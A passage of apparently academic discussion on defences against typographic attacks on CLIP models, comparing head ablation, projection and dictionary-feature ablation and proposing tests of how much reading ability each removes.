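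*QuISE* tests Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify against attacks but leaves them out of its reading tests, because CLIP classifiers cannot answer open-ended questions. However, CLIP can choose the right word from a list. Hufe and colleagues tested this on cropped words after switching off heads, and Materzyńska and colleagues tested it with their "forget to spell" projection. Both defences made CLIP worse at reading, although switching off heads barely lowered its accuracy on clean images of objects.

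The gains that Liu and colleagues reported on RIO-Bench with both of their methods came from its object questions. The text questions would show how much reading ability was lost, which matters particularly because the researchers switched off the heads' output for every patch, not only for a class token.

No published study seems to test how well CLIP reads after a defence switches off dictionary features. Joseph and colleagues reported accuracy on attacked photographs and on ImageNet after switching off 495 features. Testing the model on the cropped words that Materzyńska and colleagues used would be a simple way to measure how much reading is lost. If the 495 features respond to lettering in general, switching them off should make all words harder to recognise. A dictionary with features for individual words would allow a narrower defence, in which a user switches off "goose" and "cat"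 when classifying animals and leaves "exit" and "poison" on.
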